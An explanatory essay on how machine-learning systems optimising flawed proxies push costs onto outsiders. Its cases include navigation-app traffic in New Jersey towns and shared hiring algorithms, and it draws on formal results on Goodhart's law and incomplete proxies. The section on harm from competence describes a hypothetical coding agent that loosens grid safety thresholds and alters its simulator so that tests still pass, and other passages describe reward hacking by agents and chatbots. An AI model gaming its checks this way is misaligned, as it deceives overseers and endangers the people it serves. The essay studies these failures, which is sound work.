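# How badly managed machine learning amplifies harm and passes its costs to outsiders

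## What are a flawed objective, an amplified harm and a negative externality?

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Companies and governments use it to rank posts, price rides, sort job applications, estimate what patients will cost and predict which road will be quickest. Nearly all of these systems work by optimisation. People choose a quantity, and the software searches for the settings or decisions that make it as high or low as possible. The gains are often real and go mostly to those who run or use the system, but some of the costs fall on other people because nobody included their losses in the quantity. Economists have had terms for such costs for about a century, and most of them apply here.

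Haywood Avenue is a residential street in Piscataway, New Jersey. In CBS News New York's *Piscataway, N.J. residents say traffic apps are disrupting their quiet neighborhood*, local officials say navigation apps send rush-hour drivers through the area to save them a few minutes on the way to Interstate 287. Cars waiting to turn left at the end of the street back up for blocks and obstruct driveways. One woman waited more than 20 minutes to get out of hers. The drivers benefit from the route, but she doesn't, whether or not she has the app.

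### The basic terms

The objective is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximise or minimise. In a navigation app it is more or less the user's travel time. Waze, which Google owns, is "designed for one thing: to save you time on car trips", according to Engadget's *Waze vs Google Maps*, and it reroutes drivers onto back roads more readily than Google Maps does. The exact rule is not public. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) assumes the simplest rule that fits, which is that the app sends drivers through a town whenever that is quicker than the highway. Under such a rule, the app would send drivers through the town to save ten seconds, regardless of how many driveways they passed.

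A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people actually want. Travel time might stand in for a good journey through places that still work for the people who live in them, which is hard to measure, and health spending might stand in for health need. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, describes three levels of specification for a system's task. The ideal specification is what the designers want, such as a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula they write down, which might penalise the robot for slowness and for coming too close to other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. An objective is flawed when the design specification leaves out or distorts something that matters, so that a better score can go with a worse result.

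Rudner and Toner judge the formula by how well it matches what its designers want. If the designers of a navigation app don't care what happens on Haywood Avenue, their formula may match their wishes perfectly and the woman still can't leave her driveway. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that a system with a well-specified objective can do harm when its designer is indifferent.

The operator is the organisation that deploys a system and decides how to run it. An outsider is anyone the system affects who had no part in choosing its objective, whether or not they use it. A negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the operator does not pay. The economist Arthur Pigou located the problem in the gap between private cost, which falls on whoever acts, and social cost, which includes everyone's costs. A Pigouvian tax charges the actor for the difference. *Rethinking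 Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) summarises Ronald Coase's alternative, in which bargaining can settle the matter without a tax when property rights are clear and bargaining costs little.

Suppose 300 cars take the shortcut one morning and each saves three minutes, or 900 minutes in all, while residents lose 400 minutes to the queue. Society gains 500 minutes overall, but there is still an externality of 400 minutes, because the residents who lost time are not the drivers who saved it, and nobody compensates them. If the residents instead lose 1,200 minutes, society loses 300 minutes overall, but the app's objective still shows 900 minutes saved. Bargaining doesn't look promising here either. No resident owns the right to a quiet public road, different strangers drive past each morning, and Piscataway's mayor says New Jersey officials had no luck when they approached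 the app companies.

To internalise a cost is to make the operator, or the objective, carry it. Taxes, liability and regulation can do this from outside. Nokhiz and colleagues also write it straight into the formula:

f(x) = f_own(x) + γ·E⁻(x) − δ·E⁺(x)

Here x is the decision, f_own is its cost by the organisation's own goals, E⁻ and E⁺ are the harms and benefits to everyone else, and γ and δ are weights. The system minimises the total. For a navigation app, f_own would be drivers' travel time and E⁻ the minutes that residents lose. If both weights are zero, the system minimises only drivers' travel time. Someone still has to measure E⁻ and justify a value for γ, which is harder than writing the formula.

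Kulynych and colleagues define the externality more exactly. B is the real benefit to society of running a system in a given way, and B̂ is the benefit as the operator has modelled it. They assume a public-spirited operator that considers all the settings with the best available trade-offs between profit and B̂, and picks the one with the highest B̂, called θ*. Had it known the true B, it would have picked a setting called θ°. The externality is ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°), and it is negative when society ends up worse off than it could have been. For a well-behaved class of benefit functions, they show that the loss grows roughly with the square of a small modelling error, so doubling the error about quadruples the loss. Even a well-meaning operator therefore does damage if it misjudges what benefits other people, and they expect larger externalities from operators that gain by pushing costs onto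 others. The definition clarifies the term but doesn't provide a way to measure an externality, because nobody can compute B for a real town, and they concede that no function captures everything people need.

### How much worse, compared with what?

Amplification is the increase in a harm over a stated baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. Leonia, New Jersey, has about 9,200 residents and sits next to the George Washington Bridge into New York. Its mayor said in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018) that about 4,000 cars used to enter the town during the morning and evening rush, and that the number rose to 12,000 when there was a tie-up at the bridge. Because the higher figure is for times when the bridge was backed up, navigation apps may not account for all 8,000 extra cars.

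But the larger number describes days when the bridge jams, and the smaller one seems to describe the past in general. Leonia had been a popular detour for decades before the apps, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), so some drivers must have cut through on bad days too. If 8,000 of them did so (a made-up figure, since the mayor gave no earlier count for a jammed day), the apps added 4,000 cars and increased through traffic by half. Compared with no through traffic at all, the apps would be to blame for all 12,000. The sensible baseline is usually the same service, on the same kind of day, without the optimised system. Waze's statement called the spreading of congestion a problem "that existed long before GPS apps", which is true but doesn't show how much the apps added.

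The boundary of the area measured matters as much as the date. A lawyer who sued over Leonia's traffic restrictions argued that they pushed drivers into neighbouring towns, and the mayor said he aimed to redirect traffic, not reduce it. A region could see no change in total driving, or even a small gain, while one town's burden triples. The claim that the apps made traffic worse can therefore be checked only if it specifies a place and a baseline, for example that they put more cars on Leonia's side streets on jammed mornings than the same jams did before.

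### Errors, unequal treatment, misuse and systems that work

Complaints about these systems mix four situations that need different repairs. In one, the system fails at the task it was built for. James Campbell's horseshoe driveway in Southfield, Michigan, opens onto two streets, and some apps appear to show it as a through road. Drivers meet the parked cars and cut across his lawn, as he explains in 7 News Detroit's *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*. The drivers lose time as well, so the operator has a commercial reason to correct the map, although the Campbells' repeated reports haven't led to a correction.

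Unequal treatment concerns who bears a system's mistakes. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. Rudner and Toner report that the model learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool. The model didn't have to malfunction to produce these ratings, because it used similarity to past hires as a proxy for being a good candidate.

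Misuse requires someone who deliberately manipulates the system. A resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, faked car accidents to confuse Waze and keep its drivers away. Whether this is misuse is debatable, since Kulynych and colleagues count such false signals among the legitimate defences of people outside a system whom it harms. They call these defences "protective optimization technologies", the POTs of their title. Operators can also act in bad faith. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) cites a class action which alleged that Facebook had inflated its figures for time spent watching videos by as much as 900% to raise advertising revenue.

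Haywood Avenue fits none of these descriptions. The street is real, the route does save time, and no one has tampered with anything. The system works as specified while outsiders bear the harm. One way to tell this situation from an error is to imagine a perfect version of the product. Perfect maps would keep drivers off Campbell's lawn, but in Piscataway, better maps and faster traffic data would only help the app find the shortcut sooner. Fairness fixes don't solve the problem either, because, as Overdorf and colleagues point out, an app could share out good routes among its users with complete fairness and still clog the streets those routes cross.

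Real cases often mix these categories. According to Fox News' *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, empty Waymo robotaxis circled cul-de-sacs in Atlanta for a couple of weeks, and a resident counted 50 cars in one early-morning hour. Waymo said it stations cars where people often hail them, which is the service working as intended. It also said it had acted to address "this routing behavior", which sounds like admitting a fault.

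Uber, the ride-hailing company, has nearly all of these problems, and fixing any one would leave the others in place. Kulynych and colleagues report evidence that customers' ratings are biased against minority drivers. Low ratings can get a driver blocked, so the rules treat groups unequally even if the code never refers to race. Pay is low for drivers of every group, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to the optimisation working as intended. Congestion, pollution and blocked bike lanes affect people who never ordered a ride. Drivers have switched off their apps together to trigger the higher "surge" price, then switched them on again. Every driver Campbell managed to question on his lawn was working for Uber, but the company lets its drivers use other firms' navigation apps, so the faulty map may not be its own.

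### Whom an objective can leave out

Overdorf and colleagues list seven externalities that they consider common in optimisation systems. The examples with invented details below are only illustrations.

- Non-users and their surroundings sit outside the model. Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people who live along its routes and don't use it.
- Users whom the operator counts as low-value get less. Pokémon Go, a phone game that places creatures on a map of the real world for players to catch, put fewer of them in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods.
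- The operator experiments, and others carry the risk. An app that tries an unfamiliar back road to learn how long it takes would collect the data while the street collects the cars.
- Errors pile up on minorities. If 95 people in every 100 belong to one group, a model that is right about all of them and wrong about everyone else is 95% accurate.
- Developers build a system on data from one setting, and it flounders when the operator deploys it in another.
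- The system reaches its target by a shortcut that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking.
- The hunt for more accurate predictions leads to mass data collection and concentrates power in a few companies.

This catalogue comes from a position paper that draws on reported cases, and it doesn't show how common each item is. It also uses "externality" more broadly than economists do. A textbook externality falls on a third party, whereas several of these fall on users, who could in principle leave. Nokhiz and colleagues defend the wider use with an office example. A company staggers its employees' trips to the water cooler to cut waiting time, which breaks up conversations that help people share ideas and build trust. The employees are inside the firm, but the researchers count them as external because the objective leaves out their goals and they had no say in it. That seems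 right for software that people can't easily refuse. The argument is weaker if anyone with an unmet wish counts as an outsider, because every product would then count as harming someone. Anyone alleging harm should at least say what the harm is and who bears it.

### Poor administration

Poor administration means faults in how an operator chooses, tests, monitors and stops a system, as distinct from faults in the learning algorithm. The distinction matters because the algorithm optimises whatever objective it is given. If the operator adds a penalty for residential streets, the same routing software will minimise the new total just as it did the old one. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which replacing "maximise" with "minimise" makes the method return the worst decision instead of the best, though the result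 is still formally "optimal".

Inspecting the model won't reveal who was at fault. A shirt company picks its textile supplier by lowest cost, and the cheapest factory turns out to have dangerous working conditions. Leaving those conditions out of the formula was careless if the company's analysts didn't know about them and deliberate if they did. The formula is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires looking at what people knew and decided. Nokhiz and colleagues sort the bad practice behind such outcomes into ignorance, error and "immediacy of interests", a fixation on short-term gains. Their example of ignorance is the water cooler, and their example of error is Amazon's recruitment system, which assumed that past hires were a sound guide.

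Overdorf and colleagues distrust the terms "flaw" and "accident". They argue that people who use them assume operators would fix the problem if they had the tools, when some objectives may be exactly what the operator intended. For example, a system that lowers drivers' pay to increase a company's profit is not malfunctioning.

Technical limits explain part of the harm, though rarely all of it. Rudner and Toner stress that learning systems force designers to write down a simplified proxy for their goal, and that no available method guarantees a good one. Goodwill may not be enough either, as Niantic struggled when it tried to correct the uneven map in Pokémon Go. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze could afford to account for every peculiarity of every street, let alone for the combined effect of several competing apps on a town.

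An operator that judges a route along Haywood Avenue by whether its users arrived sooner will count it as a success, and if it listens only to users, it will not hear from the street's residents. It is even harder for residents to stop the traffic. Leonia's mayor said that Waze and Google would drop his town's streets only if they appeared as restricted roads, so the town restricted 60 of them to residents and local visitors at peak times. In August 2018 a New Jersey court declared the ordinances void because the state's transport department had never approved them (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The following month, the borough passed revised versions and prepared to ask the department for approval.

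## Why does optimising harder make the unmeasured costs worse?

The routing software that fills Haywood Avenue with traffic does not count the time residents lose. A better optimiser can leave them even worse off, because most things people value draw on the same limited resources, such as road space, attention or money. Once an optimiser has made all the improvements that harm nobody, it can raise its score further only by taking resources from whatever the score omits.

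### A model with four things worth having

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise this argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), called attributes. Each attribute measures something people value, and the true value U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Only states that satisfy the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The designers give the optimiser a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes, and the optimiser changes the state step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

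Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality (meaningful interactions), diversity of content and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy. Before optimisation, the service shows posts in chronological or random order, and diversity and well-being start high.

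Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting numbers, so the states below are made up to fit their formula. No attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Diversity + well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 0 | 14.14 |

Every state in the table uses the whole budget of 100. At first the proxy and true value rise together, so the designers could easily conclude that they chose a good proxy. Beyond (5, 5, 5, 5) the proxy keeps rising while true value falls, and by the end the service is worth less than before anyone optimised it.

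The turn happens because each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the one before. Near the start, the reduction is about a seventh of a unit. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it is a whole unit, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it is about seven. The final step in the table adds only 0.14 to the proxy and removes the last 2 units of diversity and well-being combined. The optimiser still takes this step because the proxy measures neither diversity nor well-being.

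The totals also don't show who bears the losses. Revenue goes to the operator, but community well-being includes that of people who never open the app and had no say in how it ranks posts. True value is at its maximum at (5, 5, 5, 5), but by then diversity and well-being have lost a combined 4 units. As in the example of the 300 cars, outsiders can lose while society as a whole gains. Engagement quality is harder to assign to insiders or outsiders, because users enjoy it but didn't choose the objective either.

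### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 in the paper covers any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the optimiser settles at a final state s*, then s*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, where bₖ is the lowest value that attribute can take.

Suppose well-being were still above its floor at the final state. The optimiser could lower it slightly, use the room this frees to raise revenue slightly, and remain within the constraint. This would raise the proxy, so that state can't have been final.

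Reaching a floor isn't necessarily a disaster, as the floor may be perfectly tolerable. Theorem 2 deals with how bad things can get. Take any level of true value u and collect all the possible states that are worth at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when this collection is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, optimising any incomplete proxy can push true value down to any level if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The converse also holds, so the guarantee requires compactness.

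The reasoning resembles the first proof. The collection of states worth u or more is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can raise the score further by lowering an omitted attribute a little and raising a measured one. This new state scores higher than any state worth u or more, so an optimiser that pushes the proxy as high as it can must end up at a state worth less than u.

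Suppose x is measured, y is unmeasured, true value is x + y, and the constraint is x² + y ≤ 100. If y can't fall below 0, the optimiser raises x to 10 and true value is 10. If y can fall to −300, the optimiser raises x to 20 and true value is −280. Doubling x from 10 to 20 has lowered y by 300. Cases where the guarantee holds typically have diminishing returns like these. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. Theorem 2 holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows and U and C meet some technical requirements.

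### Small mistakes and large ones

The externality gap ΔB of Kulynych and colleagues can quantify the damage in the ranking example. An operator that mistook revenue plus engagement quality for the whole social benefit would choose (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), which gives a true total of 14.14. An operator that knew the true sum would choose (5, 5, 5, 5), which gives 20. The gap is 14.14 − 20 = −5.86.

Leaving out two attributes is a large error. If the proxy instead includes all four but gives diversity and well-being a weight of 0.9 rather than 1, the optimiser settles near (5.26, 5.26, 4.73, 4.73), and true value is only about 0.03 below its maximum. With a weight of 0.8 the shortfall is 0.12, so doubling the error slightly more than quadruples the loss. Kulynych and colleagues derive this roughly quadratic growth for small errors.

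They assume that the utility functions are strictly concave, which means each looks like a single smooth hill, and that the operator has nearly reached the top of its own modelled hill. If a little weight then moves from the operator's model of social benefit to the true one, the true benefit improves at a rate at least proportional to the square of its slope at the operator's chosen setting. A steep slope there means that the operator stopped well short of the top of the true-benefit hill.

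A proxy with a small error can do little net harm and still move a good deal of value from one group to another. In the ranking example, diversity and well-being together lose 0.54 when the weight is 0.9 and 1.17 when it is 0.8, so the outsiders' loss roughly doubles when the error doubles. At 0.8, they lose almost ten times what society loses overall, because most of their loss is someone else's gain.

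Outside the smooth-hill setting, even a small error in the proxy can greatly reduce the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward M for reaching its goal and passes through an instrumental state on the way. The proxy is correct everywhere except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for being in the instrumental state. After reaching the goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again, so M is small when averaged over time. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay in the instrumental state forever, and the agent never earns the reward the designers cared about.

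Checking that a proxy agrees with people in most cases doesn't help much either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. The agent values three of them exactly as people do but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. On settings picked at random it agrees with people three times out of four, but a strong optimiser with those values would choose the crash every time. They also prove that when the states form a continuous range, a proxy can match the true values as closely as anyone likes almost everywhere and still peak at the worst possible state. To construct it, they add a very thin spike to the true value function at that state. They acknowledge that such a proxy isn't natural, and that they have shown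 only that it exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As a proverb it gives no indication of when the breakdown occurs or how bad it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this with a simple equation:

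M = G + ξ

M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ (xi) is the error between them. An organisation has many candidates, such as job applicants, research papers or versions of a ranking algorithm, and keeps only the top fraction α by M. Optimising harder means making α smaller. El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine whether M and G are still correlated among the candidates that remain.

The effect of optimising harder depends mainly on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often extremely large errors occur. A normal distribution (the bell curve) has a light tail. Very large errors are so rare that the connection between M and G weakens only extremely slowly at the top. If the error instead follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, and G can only range from 0 to 1, the average G among the selected candidates improves for a while and then stays flat, however much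 further M rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, because further optimisation is useless but harmless.

With a power law, extreme errors are far more common. As the cut-off rises, average G among the selected candidates first rises, then falls back towards what a random choice would have given. Over part of that range, M and G are negatively correlated among those selected, which is called strong Goodhart. For example, under one power law, errors of at least x average about 1.67 times x. If the cut-off is 10, a candidate with G = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. Those who pass have an average error of 15, so their average M is 16. A candidate with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those who pass have an average M of 16.67. The worse candidates who pass therefore score higher on average than the better ones.

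How hard an organisation can safely select depends heavily on whether the measure's errors are normal or heavy-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximations imply that with normal errors the measure stays useful until selection reaches about one candidate in 50 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, they advise against keeping fewer than the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If values of the goal have a heavier tail than the errors, however, the measure works better the harder the organisation selects.

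All of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so the worst outcome is that optimisation loses the gains it made. Negative externalities are worse because they make the error depend on the goal. In the ranking example, M is revenue plus engagement quality and G is the sum of all four attributes, so the error is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, and it rises when that sum falls. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, without independence, pushing M upwards can make the average G fall without limit if the error has its heaviest tails where G is lowest. This can happen even if the error averages zero at every level of G.

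El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback loops produce heavy tails, and they illustrate this with a toy recommender. Its user has a fixed underlying taste, but what the user asks for drifts towards whatever the service has already shown them. The measure used to choose between algorithms understates how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real services, but it does show how a test on fixed data can favour an algorithm that does badly once its own output has changed the user.

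### Harm from competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when an agent (an AI system that takes actions rather than only producing text) has a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, the severe risk comes from the agent being very capable. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, while one with superhuman ability and an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world in pursuit of that goal.

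Their more practical example is a coding agent that manages the software of an energy grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A clumsy agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a highly capable one could loosen the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score would improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. An operator could forbid this trick after discovering it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

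To make this precise, they compare two baselines. The contemporary value is the best result available from acting with no knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences, roughly what the world is worth before anyone deploys the system. The primordial value is the best result from skilfully optimising a goal unrelated to those preferences. They call an outcome catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two. They prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain for the outcome to stay above that threshold. The bound is the product of two quantities, roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes a plan must list because most will turn out to be unattainable.

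For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes, which would be hopeless. These are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. In a simplified version of the model, every outcome is either acceptable or not. If one outcome in a hundred is acceptable, one in a million is attainable and the agent must succeed half the time, the formula gives about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is only a minimum, but it is not prohibitive. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous in the coding case. The main thing to find out before accepting the large numbers seems to be how far human preferences generalise from one situation to another.

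Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, about an agent that maximises λ times the proxy, minus a penalty for departing from its default behaviour. λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure, and a small λ keeps the agent close to the default. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about preferences can beat the contemporary value at some level of pressure. They call this Goldilocks' Law, because too much pressure leads to catastrophe and too little achieves nothing. In the ranking example, the right pressure takes the service to (5, 5, 5, 5) and no further.

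The law guarantees that some suitable proxy and pressure exist. An operator's existing proxy may not be suitable, and the law gives no way to find the right λ without seeing the true value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a further problem with the same kind of penalty, which developers use when they train chatbots against a learned model of human approval. Suppose one bizarre reply gets a mistaken score of 10,000. A chatbot that gives this reply once every thousand conversations raises its average score by about 10 and barely departs from its default behaviour, so the penalty is small and users are served no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that such solutions exist whenever the scores have a heavy tail. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, easing the penalty keeps improving true quality.

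Kwa and colleagues also examined two openly available approval models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly good news about those two models, which were small even at the time. But the researchers think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, in which case their reassuring theorem doesn't apply.

### When a proxy does no harm

Several assumptions in the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model can fail, which changes its prediction of harm. One is that every unit of an attribute omitted from the objective uses up resources that could have gone to a measured one. Many attributes don't compete like this, and optimisation doesn't push an omitted attribute down unless doing so improves the score. A shorter drive usually burns less fuel, so a navigation app that minimises time may cut emissions even though they aren't in its objective.

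Floors matter just as much. In the ranking example, suppose a rule prevented diversity and well-being from falling below 5 each. Optimising the same crude proxy as hard as possible would then lead to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. If the rule set the floor at 7, nothing could change, and the service would stay at 16. Leonia's attempt to close its streets to through traffic was in effect an attempt to raise a floor from outside.

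Whether optimising the proxy helps overall also depends on the starting point. A badly run service at (1, 1, 1, 1) wastes most of its budget and is worth 4. Optimising the proxy raises that to 14.14, although diversity and well-being still fall from a combined 2 to nothing. The model also treats the budget as fixed, whereas better technology may enlarge it. If the limit on the sum of squares rose from 100 to 200, the optimiser would end at (10, 10, 0, 0), worth 20. Society as a whole would be better off than at the original 16, but people who relied on diversity and well-being would have lost both. Theorem 1 applies whatever the size of the budget, so growth alone doesn't protect outsiders.

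Measuring everything helps less than one would expect. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy is harmful, and Cross and colleagues report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies with missing attributes. A proxy might instead include every attribute but be simpler than people's real values. Cross and colleagues therefore analyse proxies that increase with all the right attributes but imply the wrong trade-offs between them.

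Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. There is a proxy covering every attribute that leads a strong optimiser to a result worth η (eta) or less to people if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. In the ranking example, (10, 0, 0, 0) lies on the frontier and is worth 10, so a proxy that includes well-being could still steer the service there. In their own example, an agent runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong exchange rate between the two, it will sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

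A proxy with all the right attributes can produce the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has an odd shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural". Such a proxy also guarantees that the optimiser ends up on the frontier of that set, so it won't waste anything. They can't give a probability for the worst state, because nobody knows which proxies training tends to produce.

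### Changing the objective while the system runs

The most artificial assumption may be that the designers set the proxy once and never intervene again, since real operators often change their objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore analyse what happens if a person can replace the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals.

An optimiser with no restrictions on its behaviour might destroy a great deal of well-being for a little extra revenue before anyone could react, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. An efficient optimiser, by contrast, reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so serves a measured one. If the optimiser is efficient, the person should put into the proxy whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, meaning those for which a little more adds the most value relative to the resources it uses. Near the current state,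 any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in true value.

At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality are each seven times as sensitive as diversity or well-being, so the designers' original proxy was right at that point. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equally sensitive and the guarantee no longer holds, which is the signal to stop. The mistake in the original story was that nobody revised the proxy or halted the system when it reached that point.

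Another option is to forbid any change to the attributes that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but no gain is possible from (1, 1, 7, 7), because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the two ideas work best together. In each round, the proxy contains the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the other attributes stay fixed. In the first round, revenue and well-being move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, which raises true value from 16 to 18. In the second, engagement quality and diversity do the same, and true value reaches its maximum of 20.

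This procedure requires an efficient optimiser that doesn't change the world faster than people can respond or interfere with their ability to change the proxy. Someone also has to know the current sensitivities, and in the example the first round requires a measure of well-being, which the designers left out because it was so hard to measure. Marklund and colleagues also expect regular updating to improve on a proxy fixed in advance, since the designer can comment on what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

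Updating also depends on the operator wanting true value to be high. In the ranking example, the operator should stop when revenue reaches 5, but it can still raise revenue to 7.07 by continuing.

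## How do the harms spread beyond the people a system was built for?

An operator that keeps raising revenue after it should have stopped harms the community around its own service, but the damage can also spread much further. Many institutions may buy the same model and repeat its mistakes. A system's decisions may shape the records it later learns from. People may change their behaviour to suit a score, at the expense of competitors who don't. Several optimisers may act on the same road network or market and produce results that none of their operators intended. Researchers have measured some of these effects in real hiring decisions and prices, but most of the evidence on policing and traffic comes from simulations.

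### Replication: the same refusal everywhere

Several employers rejected Kyle Behm's job applications. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells his story from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. One prejudiced manager would have denied Behm one job, but a fault in shared software hurt his chances at every firm that used it.

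In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and so share its flaws, much as farmers who all plant one crop are exposed to the same disease. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company has the same criteria and runs the same deterministic system (one that always gives the same answer to the same input), so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere.

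A company that audits only its own error rate can't tell whether the people it wrongly rejects are also rejected everywhere else. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with three companies and ten great candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, each has an error rate of 20%, and those two people have no company left to try. If each company wrongly rejects a different pair, each error rate is still 20%, but everyone has at least two companies left to try.

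Toups and colleagues looked for this pattern in nine commercial classifiers, three each for text, faces and speech. On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three speech systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their mistakes were independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. Joint failures exceeded the rate expected by chance on all eleven datasets. Some inputs may be harder for any system, which would produce joint failures without a shared flaw, although the researchers say they had no difficulty labelling the examples they inspected.

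Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, only about 10% of its gains came on items that both its competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected. Amazon's sentiment software corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, but at least one competitor already got each of those items right.

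The best evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current employees from random people in its database. It reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against several applications.

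On average, the software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications, which usually meant that no human looked at them. If rejections were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation at all. That is only about 20 people, but chance at the average rate would produce fewer than one. These comparisons are rough, since some positions rejected more people than others. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found more people rejected everywhere they applied than chance predicted, however many positions they had applied to.

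Identical models explain little of this. Different employers shared 42 models, but few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies. More often, different models weighted the same stored results similarly. The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants against 495 models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52. Because people don't apply to 495 jobs, the researchers also drew models from those an applicant might plausibly have encountered. In that test, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

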